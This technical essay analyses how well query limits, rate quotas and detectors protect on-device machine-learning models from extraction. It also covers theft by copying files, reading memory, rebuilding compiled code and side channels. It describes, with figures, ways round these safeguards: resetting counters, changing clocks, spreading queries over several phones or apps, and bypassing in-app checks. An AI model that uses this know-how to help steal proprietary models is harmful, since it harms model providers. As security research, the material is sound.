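Many phones also have replay-protected storage, a small area of the storage chip that shares a secret key with the protected part of the processor. Every instruction to write there carries an authentication code calculated from the key, the data and the number of writes so far. The chip rejects any instruction with an outdated write count, so an attacker can't record an instruction and send it again later. When the processor reads the data, it sends a new random number and accepts only an authenticated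 reply that contains that number, which rules out old replies.

Both mechanisms protect a stored count from rollback, but software still has to increase it. If the attacker edits the app to skip this step, the counter stays at zero and the file matches it. The counting code therefore needs protection too, but Huckelberry and colleagues note that many microcontrollers have no trusted execution environment to provide it.

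Hanzlik and colleagues mention a software alternative that spreads the record over several machines. If the others have stored the latest state, rolling back one machine doesn't erase it. This works only if the attacker doesn't own all the machines and the device can reach the others, which it can't do offline.

### Counting wears out flash memory

Even if nobody tampers with the query count, storing it can wear out a microcontroller's flash memory. Flash keeps data without power, but a program has to erase a whole page before it can rewrite any part of it, and each erasure wears the page a little.

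Consider a sensor that makes one inference a second, with flash pages of 2 KB that survive 10,000 erasures. These are illustrative assumptions, and real chips differ. For each query the device saves an eight-byte record, perhaps the time and the running total. A page holds 2,048 / 8 = 256 records, so the device fills it in a little over four minutes. The page's lifetime is

$$256 \times 10{,}000 \times 1\ \text{second} = 2.56\ \text{million seconds} \approx 30\ \text{days}.$$

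The device can spread the wear by using many pages in turn. To last ten years, it would need 124 pages, or 248 KB. That is about a quarter of the storage on the DISCO-F746NG board, which also has to hold the model and the program.

Smaller records would also help. On a chip that lets software change single bits in an erased page, the device can mark each query by changing one bit. A 2 KB page has 16,384 bits, so one page would last more than five years. Other chips write only in fixed units of several bytes, which rules this method out.

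Another option is to save the count only once every 100 queries, which would extend the life of one page from 30 days to about eight years. Between saves, the count exists only in working memory and disappears when the power goes off. An attacker could make 99 queries, cut the power and start again, and the stored count would stay at zero. Collecting 50,000 answers this way takes 506 rounds. If each restart takes two seconds, the restarts add only 17 minutes in total.

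The device can avoid this loss by recording 100 queries as used before it answers the first, so that cutting the power wastes whatever remains of the 100. This stops the attacker's trick, but an honest user with a loose battery could lose much of the allowance without getting any answers.

A manufacturer can reduce flash wear to an acceptable level by giving up some storage or convenience, but this does not stop an owner who can overwrite the query count.

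### Changing the clock

An attacker who has emptied the example token bucket can refill its 100 tokens by moving the device's clock forward ten minutes. Getting 50,000 answers this way takes 500 full buckets. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, the attacker would get the same number by moving the date forward 49 times.

Phones and computers let their owners change the date for good reasons. A device whose battery has been flat for a month may restart with the wrong time, and without a connection only the owner can correct it. A simple microcontroller may not keep track of the date at all.

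Most devices also count the time since they were switched on, and changing the date doesn't affect this count. The app could add tokens only for time it has recorded the device running. An attacker would then gain nothing by restarting the device, but a customer who switches it on for five minutes a day would get only five minutes' worth of tokens. The count also depends on an oscillator, a component that produces regular electrical pulses. If the oscillator is a separate part on the circuit board, someone with the right tools can replace it with a faster one.

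The device can get the date from a satellite receiver without an internet connection, but the owner controls the antenna and can feed the receiver a false signal. A server can sign the current time so that the owner can't forge a later one, but the device then has to contact the server.

A provider could avoid needing a clock by setting a lifetime limit, such as 50,000 queries. A sensor that makes one inference a second would reach that limit in under 14 hours.

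### How long an attack takes without a working limit

Once the attacker has removed the limit, the speed of the device determines how long extraction takes. The table compares an attack that needs 50,000 queries with one that needs 20 million, as the DataFree attack did. The assumed speeds represent a small model (1 ms per answer), a larger one (100 ms) and a language model that writes several sentences (10 seconds). All times are for one device or account running continuously.

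| How fast the attacker gets answers | 50,000 queries | 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day, with a working cap | 50 days | 55 years |
| One every 10 seconds, no cap | 5.8 days | 6.3 years |
| One every 100 ms, no cap | 83 minutes | 23 days |
| One every 1 ms, no cap | 50 seconds | 5.6 hours |

Removing the cap makes even very inefficient attacks on small models practical. When the model is a language model on a phone, the phone's speed still limits the attacker, although 100 phones would finish the 50,000 queries in 83 minutes.

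Atrey and colleagues timed a simpler attack on models that recognise activities such as walking and sitting from phone sensor data. Their attacker sent random inputs to find out which answers a model could give. Against a neural network, the attack stopped finding new answers after 0.09 seconds if the attacker knew which measurements the model used, and after 18 seconds if the attacker also had to fill in 1,000 irrelevant ones. Copying a model is much harder than listing its possible answers and takes thousands of queries by their estimate, but a device can answer those quickly too.

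Some devices are harder to query at full speed. A sensor may accept input only through its microphone or camera, so the attacker has to play each sound or display each picture. At one picture a second, 50,000 queries take about 14 hours. An attacker who can open the device may be able to disconnect the camera and send data through its cable.

### The quotas in Android and Apple's systems

Phone makers already limit the use of their built-in language models, and they do it in the operating system, where an app can't edit the limits. On Android, the model, Gemini Nano, runs inside a system service called AICore. Apps send their requests to AICore and get the answers back from it, so on an unaltered phone AICore is in the position of Anderson's reference monitor.

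According to Google's documentation for app developers, *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, AICore gives each app a quota. An app that sends too many requests in a short period receives a "busy" error, and Google suggests retrying after progressively longer pauses. An app that exceeds a longer-term quota, such as a daily one, receives a different error, whose name refers to a battery-use quota. AICore also refuses requests from any app that isn't currently on the screen. Google publishes no figures for the quotas, so readers can't calculate from the documentation how long 50,000 queries would take.

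An owner who wants to alter Android usually has to unlock the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system and checks that it is genuine. Google's documentation, as quoted by Android Authority, says the text-summarising feature doesn't support phones with unlocked bootloaders. This blocks one obvious way around the quota, but an attacker can still use several unaltered phones. The quota also applies to each app separately, so an attacker may be able to get several quotas on one phone by using several apps.

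Apple's limits depend more on what the device is doing. In *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a June 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explained that the operating system limits how many requests the model handles at once and makes the rest wait. On iPhones, it may slow or cancel excessive requests from apps in the background. Another Apple engineer said in the forum thread *On Performance & Backgrounding* that the system manages requests according to conditions such as heat.

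In the thread *Rate limit exceeded when using Foundation Model framework*, Ziqiao Chen of Apple's developer relations team quoted a colleague's more specific rule that the rate limit applies when a device is running on battery and the app is in the background. One developer's experience doesn't quite fit this rule. In *Overly strict foundation model rate limit when used in app extension*, the developer of a Safari browser extension reported reaching the limit after four requests sent 30 seconds apart, and added in a reply that this also happened with the device plugged in.

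Apple's on-device model has no rate limit on Macs, according to *Errors*, a page of Apple's documentation for calling the model from the Python programming language. The page lists a rate-limit error but says not to expect it on macOS. The Python software doesn't restrict simultaneous requests either, so an attacker with a suitable Mac can run a script day and night without having to disable any limit.

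These quotas keep phones cool, save battery and share the model among apps. They would stop a badly written app that calls the model thousands of times an hour. They would also hinder a developer trying to collect answers from other people's phones, because on Android the app could do so only while it was on the screen. An attacker who owns the phone can keep the app open and the charger connected. Android's quota would slow them by an unknown amount, and Apple's rule, as Chen described it, would not apply.

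Apple does count queries to the larger models that it runs on its own servers, in a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that it limits use of server-based features to keep the service reliable for everyone, and that customers will be able to pay for more. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, a developer testing a pre-release version of macOS 27 reported that the server model stopped answering after 786 requests in one day, and that the developer's app then switched to the on-device model. Restarting the program and pausing for almost five hours had not reset the count.

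## What do limits and monitoring cost the device and its honest users?

A defence that the device's owner can remove may still be worth including if it has little effect on how well the device works, because most owners will never try to remove it. In their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues suggested that monitoring patterns of queries may take more resources than a microcontroller has, and that limiting how often it makes an inference may make it less useful. Zhao and colleagues raised a similar concern about edge devices in general, where security has to be balanced against performance and battery life.

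The TinyML survey doesn't measure how limits and monitoring affect the device or its honest users, and it lists the overhead of query monitoring as an open question. Rate limiting uses almost no resources, since a token bucket stores only two numbers, which fit in 16 bytes. However, it denies honest users some answers. Monitoring uses memory, computing time and energy, and its mistakes also harm honest users.

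### Memory

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, takes

$$32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072\ \text{bytes}.$$

The DISCO-F746NG, the smallest board in the survey, could therefore hold about 110 pictures in its 340 KB of working memory if the model and the program needed no space. A complete record of 50,000 queries would take 154 MB, but the board has only 1 MB of storage.

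That is the worst case, because a detector doesn't have to keep every query. PRADA, which tests whether the distances between queries look natural, keeps only pictures that differ enough from earlier ones. In the tests reported in *PRADA*, simulated honest users sent 6,000 queries each, and the detector kept 1,804 to 3,374 of them (30 to 56 per cent). If it kept the same proportion of CIFAR-10 pictures, they would take up 5.5 to 10.4 MB, still at least five times the board's storage. A sensor that makes one inference a second sends 6,000 queries in 100 minutes. The record grows more slowly after that, because fewer new pictures differ enough from those already stored, but the board fills up well before then.

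PRADA's records of attackers can be much smaller. On the digit model, it had kept an average of 98 pictures, about 55 KB, by the time it detected the two attacks that build variants of real images. It stops recording a user when it raises an alarm. Honest users seldom trigger one, so their records keep growing and take up the most memory.

The table compares several kinds of record after 50,000 queries. PRADA also keeps one distance per query, for which the calculation allows four bytes.

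| What the device keeps | Size | Compared with 340 KB of working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Every picture | 154 MB | 450 times |
| A 32-byte fingerprint of every picture | 1.6 MB | 4.7 times |
| One distance per query | 200 KB | 59% |
| Fingerprints of the last 1,000 pictures | 32 KB | 9% |
| A token bucket | 16 bytes | less than 0.01% |

Fingerprints of all 50,000 pictures don't fit in the board's 1 MB of storage either. The two larger boards in the survey have 2 MB, but the fingerprints would leave only 0.4 MB for the model and the program. Writing the fingerprints to flash would also wear it out.

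A window of the last 1,000 fingerprints fits easily on the device, but older ones are dropped. On a sensor that makes one inference a second, the window covers less than 17 minutes. An attacker who knows its length can evade it without sending extra queries. If the attack needs 50 versions of each of 1,001 pictures, the attacker can send the first version of every picture, then the second version of every picture, and so on. Two versions of the same picture are then always separated by 1,000 others, so the earlier one has left the window by the time the next arrives.

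The device could use the same 32 KB better by keeping a random sample of the whole history. After 50,000 queries, a sample of 1,000 contains on average one of the 50 versions of each picture, and a new version has nearly a two-thirds chance of matching something in the sample. Limited memory therefore doesn't rule out a detector that looks for near-copies, although it does little against the Knockoff attack, which sends different photographs.

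### Computing time and battery life

The computing time a detector adds is easier to judge when compared with the time the model itself takes. In *Breaking TinyML*, a study of attacks, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) ran two models from MLPerf Tiny, a standard benchmark for microcontrollers, on three boards. One model sorts CIFAR-10 pictures, and the other decides whether a picture contains a person. From the average time of 1,000 queries, they calculated that 50,000 would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the board and the model, or roughly 36 to 245 milliseconds per query. The fastest board may be capable of more, since its camera delivered no more than 30 pictures a second.

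Now suppose a detector compares each new picture with earlier ones on a processor running at 100 MHz, and that it takes five clock cycles to subtract two values, square the result and add it to a total. These are illustrative assumptions. Comparing two pictures then takes

$$\frac{3{,}072 \times 5}{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.15\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

Comparing the new picture with 1,000 earlier ones takes 154 ms, which would raise the time per query on the slowest board from 245 to 399 ms. PRADA compares a picture only with those in the same predicted class, so with ten equally common classes it would make about 100 comparisons and add 15 ms, or 6 per cent. Storing 1,000 pictures would also take 3 MB, so the board would run out of memory well before the comparisons became too slow.

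Fingerprints are faster to compare because 1,000 of them take up only 32,000 bytes, but they may be slower to make. If the detector uses a neural network to give similar pictures similar fingerprints, it may need as much computation as the model it protects.

If the processor draws the same power during comparisons as during inference, its energy use rises in proportion to processing time. On the slowest board, 1,000 comparisons per query would cut the life of a battery that powers little besides inference from a year to about seven months. A hundred comparisons would shorten it by about three weeks. The effect would be smaller in a device whose radio or camera uses most of the power. Energy use is one reason given in the survey for preferring defences that developers build into a model during training, since these use no extra power once the device is running.

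### SODA, a detector for models on devices

Atrey and colleagues built SODA, a detector that runs alongside a model, and are among the few to have measured such a detector's overhead on a small computer. SODA has to react early because exploring a model's behaviour for profit takes far fewer queries than copying the model.

Its autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses each query, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct it. The protected model also works from the compressed query, so the device needs the encoder even when nobody is attacking. After $t$ queries, SODA calculates a score that Atrey and colleagues call the leakage rate:

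$$L_t = \alpha\, r_t + \beta\, d_t + \gamma\, o_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the running total of the reconstruction errors, which is high if the queries don't resemble the training data. For $d_t$, SODA finds the median distance between each new compressed query and all earlier ones, and adds up these medians. The last term measures the variety of the answers:

$$o_t = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers that fell into class $c$. It is zero if the model always gave the same answer and highest if all answers were equally common. SODA puts the three terms on a common scale, and in the main tests they had equal weights.

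The detector then compares $L_t$ with the score of the training data after the same number of queries. It raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 20 per cent in either direction. Random inputs are hard to reconstruct, so they raise the score. An attacker who makes tiny changes to one input sends many similar queries and gets similar answers, which lower the score.

Only the distance term needs the full query history. The reconstruction error is a single total, and the variety of answers needs one count per class. When Atrey and colleagues left out the distances, tiny changes became easier to detect and random inputs became harder to detect. A device with little memory could therefore store almost no record if it accepted some loss of sensitivity, although it would still need space for the autoencoder.

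The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small computer with four processor cores and 1 GB of memory, about 3,000 times as much as the DISCO-F746NG has. The researchers protected three kinds of activity-recognition model.

| Protected model | Time per query, without and with SODA | Application size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.09 s, 1.75 s | 40.5 MB, 61.5 MB | 92.5%, 90.3% |
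| Logistic regression | 0.09 s, 0.23 s | 36.8 MB, 58.6 MB | 96.1%, 92.9% |
| Neural network | 0.14 s, 0.29 s | 36.8 MB, 58.6 MB | 94.7%, 92.9% |

The random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, ran faster because compression left it fewer numbers to process. The other two models took more than twice as long. Atrey and colleagues point out that the detector can check the previous query in the background while the model answers the current one, so the user need not wait. This still uses energy, and an alarm then comes one answer late. All three models also lost roughly two to three percentage points of accuracy, which affects every user on every query.

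Most of the extra 21 to 22 MB comes from a general mathematical library, which a leaner program could omit. The autoencoder is harder to avoid, and in compact form it takes 726 KB, compared with 37 KB for the neural network it protects. Together they would fill about three-quarters of the DISCO-F746NG's storage. The network needs the encoder anyway, so only the decoder is purely a defence. If the encoder and decoder are about equal in size, the decoder alone is still about ten times as large as the network.

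SODA's distance calculation also gets slower with use, because it compares each query with all earlier ones. The 50th query needs 49 comparisons, but on a sensor that makes one inference a second, the last query of the first day would need 86,399. Atrey and colleagues designed the system for services that people use once or occasionally, such as a life insurance assessment, and excluded real-time services such as maps and fitness trackers. This also rules out sensors that run continuously, a common use of microcontrollers.

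SODA uploads its records to the provider at intervals the provider chooses, so that an attacker can't start afresh by deleting the app's files. For devices that are never online, Atrey and colleagues suggest authenticating the user and refusing to answer if the files are missing. They argue that the uploads preserve privacy because they contain compressed queries and not the originals. That argument is weak, because the provider trained the decoder, which is designed to reconstruct the originals and does so best for ordinary data from honest users. A provider that put its model on the device to keep such data private would lose part of that benefit.

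SODA encrypts the model and its records in storage but has to decrypt them in working memory, so its threat model excludes attackers who can read that memory.

### Detectors measured on microcontrollers since 2025

Newer work shows that some kinds of monitoring do fit on a microcontroller. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects inputs altered to fool a model. Such inputs cause unusual activity inside the network, which slightly changes the processor's power consumption. The detector takes 5,000 power measurements while the model's last layer runs and compares them with a reference recording for the predicted class. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the difference is too large to be normal.

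The measurements take up 10 KB, about 3 per cent of the DISCO-F746NG's working memory. On two microcontrollers, the check added about 1.64 ms to an inference of 0.96 ms, so the result took 2.7 times as long. If the check took the same time on a model that needs 245 ms per inference, it would add less than 1 per cent. In 318,400 test cases, the detector missed 40 altered inputs and flagged no normal ones.

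AdvScan examines one input at a time, however, and an attacker can copy a model using ordinary, unaltered photographs. Paul and Zuzak also assume that the defender is the device's owner, who adds a component to measure the power supply, and that the attacker has no physical access. But the person extracting an on-device model may be the device's owner, who can leave out the component.

*Michscan* (2025) uses power measurements to check whether someone has tampered with the model. On a microcontroller, it found every violation in 1,600 test cases without a false alarm, and needed measurements from only five inferences. This check wouldn't detect someone copying a model through queries, because copying doesn't change the model.

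These results weaken the claim that microcontrollers have no room for monitoring. But neither method keeps a long record of queries, which extraction detectors often need. There appear to be no published microcontroller measurements for extraction detectors from 2025 or 2026, so the survey's question remains open for extraction detection.

### Phones have room for a detector

Tsiatsikas and colleagues say that phones and similar hardware have enough computing power for the thorough security analysis and robust defences that the TinyML survey found impractical on microcontrollers.

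On a phone with 8 GB of memory, where an app can rely on about 2 GB, storing all 50,000 small pictures would take 8 per cent of the app's share, while storing only their fingerprints would take less than a tenth of 1 per cent. SODA's 22 MB of extra files would hardly matter either. A phone is also much faster than a Raspberry Pi 3.

Separate Concerns gives some reasons for caution. Memory has become so expensive that some new phones have less of it, including Google's Pixel 11 Pro, which has less than the Pixel 10 Pro. Work around the model, such as preparing inputs and copying data, can also use a lot of the device's resources, and a detector adds to that work. How much this matters depends on the task. SODA's detector took 0.158 seconds on the Raspberry Pi, which would be hard to notice when a language model writes for ten seconds but is much longer than the 33 ms a camera app has for each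 picture if it processes 30 a second.

Even so, a provider can reasonably expect a phone to run a detector. But a faster processor doesn't prevent false alarms, because they depend on how honest people use the model.

### False alarms

Atrey and colleagues reported SODA's results as percentages, from which one can recover the number of people it flagged. Their test on the neural network for activity recognition had 100 simulated attackers. SODA caught 94 per cent of them, and 91.26 per cent of its alarms were correct. The total number of alarms was therefore

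$$\frac{94}{0.9126} \approx 103,$$

of which nine were false. The overall accuracy of 88.46 per cent fits a test with 30 honest users, since SODA classified 94 attackers and 21 honest users correctly and $115/130 = 88.46$ per cent. It wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 honest users, or 30 per cent.

The researchers used data from 21 of the 30 volunteers for training and data from the other nine for testing. SODA also flagged nine people, but the published results don't show whether they were the same nine. If they were, the detector would have rejected every volunteer whose data was not used for training.

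On a model that reads handwritten digits, SODA did much better with honest users, and the same calculation gives no false alarms among 175 of them. It did worse with attackers, missing 18 of 100.

These tests had far more attackers than a real service would. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of users are attackers, that the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and that it wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest users. The proportion of alarms that point to a real attacker is

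$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With one attacker per 1,000 users and the rates from the activity test, this gives

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.94}{0.001 \times 0.94 + 0.999 \times 0.30} \approx 0.3\ \text{per cent}.$$

In a group of 1,000 users that includes one attacker, the detector would flag about 300 honest users and probably the attacker too. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one honest user in 1,000.

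The digit test can't show that SODA is that reliable. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.7 per cent, a test of 175 honest users would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no false alarms. At a 1.7 per cent rate, only about 1 alarm in 22 would be correct. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the researchers would need to test about 3,000 honest users without a false alarm.

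False alarms are a bigger problem on devices that run continuously, because the detector checks so many queries. In one setting of *PRADA* for traffic signs, 0.1 per cent of blocks of 50 honest queries produced an alarm, excluding the difficult case of a camera approaching a sign. A sensor that makes one inference a second completes 1,728 such blocks a day, so at the same rate it would produce one or two false alarms daily. The digit model had no false alarms, but its test with honest users covered only 90,000 queries, which such a sensor would make in 25 hours.

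Ordinary sensor data may also look more suspicious than the honest queries in these tests, because SODA treats small distances between queries and repetitive answers as signs of an attack. A camera above a front door sends almost the same picture for hours. An activity tracker worn by someone sitting at a desk all morning collects similar readings and gives the same answer each time. PRADA had similar trouble with cars approaching signs.

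The SODA study's comparison of two detectors doesn't show which is better for honest users. Atrey and colleagues ran their own version of PRADA on 50 queries per user, and it flagged 28 of the 30 honest users in the activity test and all 175 in the digit test. The original PRADA needs more than 50 queries before it starts testing, so it would have flagged neither honest users nor attackers.

A provider that runs an endpoint can check an alarm against other evidence, such as payment details or the activity of related accounts, before it blocks a customer. An offline device has to respond without that evidence. SODA's prototype suspends the user for a set time, which is a nuisance in an app for credit card offers but could be dangerous in a medical monitor. PRADA's alternative is to return the second or third most likely answer after an alarm. This would be worse for an honest owner, who would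 get wrong answers without knowing it.

### When honest users make more queries than an attacker

A rate limit doesn't require statistical judgements about users, but it works only if honest users need fewer queries than an attacker. Many devices don't meet this condition. A sensor that queries its model once a second makes 86,400 queries a day, more than most of the attacks described so far need in total.

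The table shows how long normal use takes to reach the number of queries used in three attacks: 250 for the attack on a credit or income model that explains its decisions, 8,000 for MixMatch, and 50,000 for the attack in *Breaking TinyML*.

| Normal use | 250 queries | 8,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video camera, 30 a second | 8 seconds | 4 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Sensor, 1 a second | 4 minutes | 2.2 hours | 14 hours |
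| Sensor, 1 a minute | 4 hours | 5.6 days | 35 days |
| App, 10 a day | 25 days | 2.2 years | 14 years |

In the last attack, described in *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry and colleagues assumed temporary physical access to the device and no knowledge of the model's parameters. They replaced the camera's signal with pictures from a second microcontroller and read the model's answer from an output pin. The pictures came from the data set used to train the original model, which gave the attacker an advantage. The resulting surrogates copied the compressed models that microcontrollers use with a fidelity of 79 to 84 per cent.

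The researchers used a surrogate to work out small changes to 1,000 test pictures that helped fool the original. The changes reduced the picture sorter's accuracy from 85.3 to 38 per cent. The person detector was harder to fool, and its largest drop in accuracy was from 86.1 to 73.4 per cent.

To make 50,000 queries take 30 days, the provider would have to limit the device to 1,667 queries a day, or one every 52 seconds. A sensor that reports whether a parking space is free could work within that limit, but a doorbell camera might miss a visitor who rings and leaves within a minute. A token bucket would let the camera save unused queries for when someone arrives, but at 30 pictures a second, a day's allowance would last 56 seconds. This supports the survey's claim that limiting inference can make a device less useful, at least for cameras and other devices that have to monitor continuously.

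A manufacturer can reduce the overlap by running the model less often. Most of a doorbell camera's pictures show an empty porch, so a simple check for movement can determine when to run the model. If that leaves 300 inferences on a normal day, a cap of 1,000 a day would rarely affect the owner and would stretch the attack to 50 days. Running the model less often would also save energy.

However, the cap would give burglars a new way to disable the camera. If the model examines 30 pictures a second whenever something moves, anyone can use up the day's 1,000 queries by waving at the lens for 34 seconds. The camera would then recognise nobody until the next day. The manufacturer could prevent this by having the model examine fewer pictures of each movement. It could also let the camera exceed the cap when someone is at the door, but an attacker who feeds pictures into the camera's cable could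 then make every query look like a visitor and so avoid the cap.

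## Can the model be taken without sending it queries?

A query limit protects a model only while its parameters stay secret. An attacker may need thousands of answers to learn a model's behaviour from them, but one who obtains the parameters has the original model and needs no queries.

Attackers who have a choice will usually take the cheapest route, so the cost of an attack is

$$C=\min\big(C_{\text{query}},\;C_{\text{file}},\;C_{\text{memory}},\;C_{\text{code}},\;C_{\text{side}}\big).$$

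The terms are the effort needed to query the model, copy its stored file, read it from memory, rebuild it from compiled code, and measure a side channel. A rate limit raises only $C_{\text{query}}$. If querying takes two weeks and copying the file takes an afternoon, a limit that stretches the querying to a year makes no difference, because the attacker can copy the file instead.

An attacker already has the file of an on-device model in some form, and how hard it is to use depends on how well the developer has protected it. The attacker would have to break into the provider's computers to get the file of a hosted model.

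### Copying the file from an app

A phone app arrives as a compressed package that anyone who downloads it can unpack. If the developer puts an unencrypted model in the package, every customer gets a copy of the model.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. Their program unpacked each app, looked for machine-learning libraries and model files, and measured how random each file's bytes were, since encrypted data looks random. It found 1,468 apps with on-device models, of which 602 (41 per cent) stored their models without encryption.

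| App store | Apps examined | Apps with on-device models | Share of those that encrypted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |

Many apps contain several models, and protection was worse when counted by model. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 (65 per cent) were unprotected, although the paper gives the figure as 77 per cent.

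Four years later, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in the review *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), ran the same program on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 model files, or 3,000 distinct models after removing exact duplicates. The attack succeeded, meaning that the file was readable, for 48.81 per cent of all the files and 33.83 per cent of the distinct models. The success rate rose between 2020 and 2023, so developers as a whole had not become more careful.

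Each readable model appeared about eight times on average (about 8,050 files contained only about 1,015 different models), while each unreadable model appeared about four times. Some of the widely copied models may be free ones that nobody wanted to hide, and neither study separates these from trade secrets. Companies that sell models seem to protect them better. In the 2020 study, more than 79 per cent of the apps that used software from SenseTime, a Chinese seller of face-recognition models, had encrypted models, compared with around 20 per cent of those that used Google's free TensorFlow software. The share of valuable models that anyone can copy is therefore probably lower than the headline figures.

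Many developers leave their models unencrypted even though decryption can be fast. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. They suspect developers skip encryption because the available tools fit too few apps, since most work only with one vendor's products or one machine-learning framework. Research tools concentrate on TensorFlow, but only about 7 per cent of the models the team collected were pure TensorFlow.

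### Reading a decrypted model from memory

Encryption protects only the stored file. Like SODA, an ordinary app has to decrypt its model in working memory before running it.

Sun and colleagues used a deliberately simple tool to try to read models from the memory of their own phones. They chose 82 apps, got the model to run in 29 of them, and recovered it from 18. The paper gives the success rate as 66 per cent, but 18 out of 29 is 62 per cent. Since many apps share the same purchased models, those 18 recoveries affected 347 apps. One lending app had encrypted each model separately, then encrypted the package containing them, but the researchers still found the models in readable form. Most of the recovered models stayed in memory until the app freed that memory.

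The success rate across all 82 apps was only 22 per cent. But many of the failures had practical causes. One banking app, for example, ran its model only for users with a local bank account, which a local competitor might well have.

Nayan and colleagues used the same tool on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete, usable model. They too ran into apps that required foreign phone numbers or bank accounts. The tool also works only if it recognises a model's format in memory, and developers now use more formats than it can recognise. Reading models from memory is therefore hard in bulk, but a competitor who wants one particular model can spend weeks extracting it.

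*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later review of the same type, describes such attacks as practical when attackers run the app on their own device, but much harder when they want to observe someone else's. Extraction needs only the attacker's own phone, because every customer receives the same model.

### Making the app run its own model

A copied model file isn't always useful, because the attacker also has to know what form the input must take and what each output means. For example, a model might expect a face cropped to a certain size and return an unlabelled list of numbers.

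Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *DeMistify* by leaving the model in the app. Their tool finds the code that prepares an input and passes it to the model, then makes the app run that code on inputs the attacker chooses. They tested it on 1,511 of the most installed Google Play apps with on-device models, as of September 2021, and got meaningful answers from 1,250 (82.73 per cent). Of the 1,511 apps, 821 stored their models in custom formats, and the tool still worked on 88 per cent of those.

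This attack does send queries, but it can work even when encryption keeps the parameters hidden. Because the tool bypasses the licence checks and other restrictions that developers build into the app, a query limit inside the app fails, and the attacker can make as many queries as the phone can answer.

The success rate applies to popular Android apps from 2021. Ren and colleagues assumed that common tools could unpack each app, so they excluded apps that developers had heavily hardened against analysis.

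### Rebuilding a model from compiled code

Some apps contain no model file in the usual sense because their developers have used a compiler, which turns a description of the model into instructions for the processor. The compiler may merge several layers into one operation and drop their names, which makes the result difficult to read. But the instructions still have to produce the right answers, so they contain the same calculations in another form.

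Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe REDLC, a 2024 tool that uses neural networks to recognise the operations in compiled code. It recovered 18 common models with 99 per cent accuracy, in a form that an attacker can run and retrain. *REOM*, from the same year, deals with model files for phones, which normally contain only what the phone needs to calculate an answer. An attacker who wants to fool a model also needs to calculate how small changes to an input affect the answer. REOM restored this ability in 92.6 per cent of 244 models from real apps. Attacks that used the restored models succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for attacks that used only inputs and outputs.

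An attacker who can rebuild the model in this way does not need a surrogate. Limiting queries then does not prevent theft or stop attackers who only want to find inputs that the model gets wrong.

### How far the figures apply to newer models

The most recent of these counts covers apps up to 2023, and there seems to be no comparable count from 2025 or 2026. Newer papers still rely on the existing counts. *NeuroDeX* (2025), which presents another tool for rebuilding compiled models, quotes the figures of 41 and 66 per cent from the 2020 study. The 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues uses the 2024 figures.

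In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues call model theft "far from trivial", even when the model is stored on the device, because developers may use their own encryption and frameworks. They distinguish between accessing a model and recovering a complete, reusable one. The failed attempts to read models from memory support their view more than the thousands of files that needed no decryption do.

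These studies also concern small models. The 15 recovered models that Sun and colleagues list as examples ranged from 60 KB to 20 MB and did jobs such as tracking faces and reading identity cards. Language models for phones and computers are far larger, and companies now send them to ordinary users. According to *Living off the Local Model* (2026), version 148 of Google's Chrome browser lets web pages use Gemini Nano on Windows, macOS, Linux and ChromeOS. The browser downloads the model the first time a site requests it and the user responds, for instance with a click. The paper examines how an intruder could misuse the model on a computer they have already broken into, not whether anyone can copy the model's parameters.

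*TZ-LLM* (2025) cites an earlier study of phone apps to warn that language models stored on phones may leak to users who remove the manufacturer's restrictions. It proposes running the model in a trusted execution environment. No one has measured how often people steal the parameters of language models from phones or browsers.

For these models, theft of the file is a bigger worry than querying, because querying is so slow. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in the campaigns against Claude, and a single phone that takes ten seconds per answer would need five years to produce that many. An attacker who can read a 4 GB model file can copy it in minutes.

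### What a side channel reveals

Even if the parameters are well hidden, the device may leak information through side channels while it computes. Zhao and colleagues divide these into software side channels, which a program can observe, and hardware side channels, which require physical measurements.

Most such attacks try to find the model's architecture, meaning the number, type and order of its layers. Response time can help reveal the number of layers, because a network with more layers usually takes longer to answer. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018) used the timings of 100 networks to learn how depth relates to speed, then estimated the depth of an unknown network from its average response time. This takes the same number of queries whatever the network's size.

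Different types of layer also differ in how they use memory and how long they run. The readings are noisy, because graphics software may calculate the same type of layer in any of seven ways. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) reduced the resulting errors by also considering how likely one type of layer is to follow another.

*CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) used electromagnetic readings and timing to tell well-known image networks apart on a graphics processor. Some networks gave off similar electromagnetic signals but differed in speed. Timing alone would not have been enough, because two versions of MobileNet took almost the same time to run.

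Researchers have also done this on the Arm Mali G52, a phone-type graphics processor. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, in a study published between 2022 and 2025, researchers identified architectures from how long each operation took. The attack was right in every case when the compiler's optimisation settings were fixed, and in 97.2 per cent of cases when the names of the operations were disguised. Disguising the names had little effect because the attack relied on the durations.

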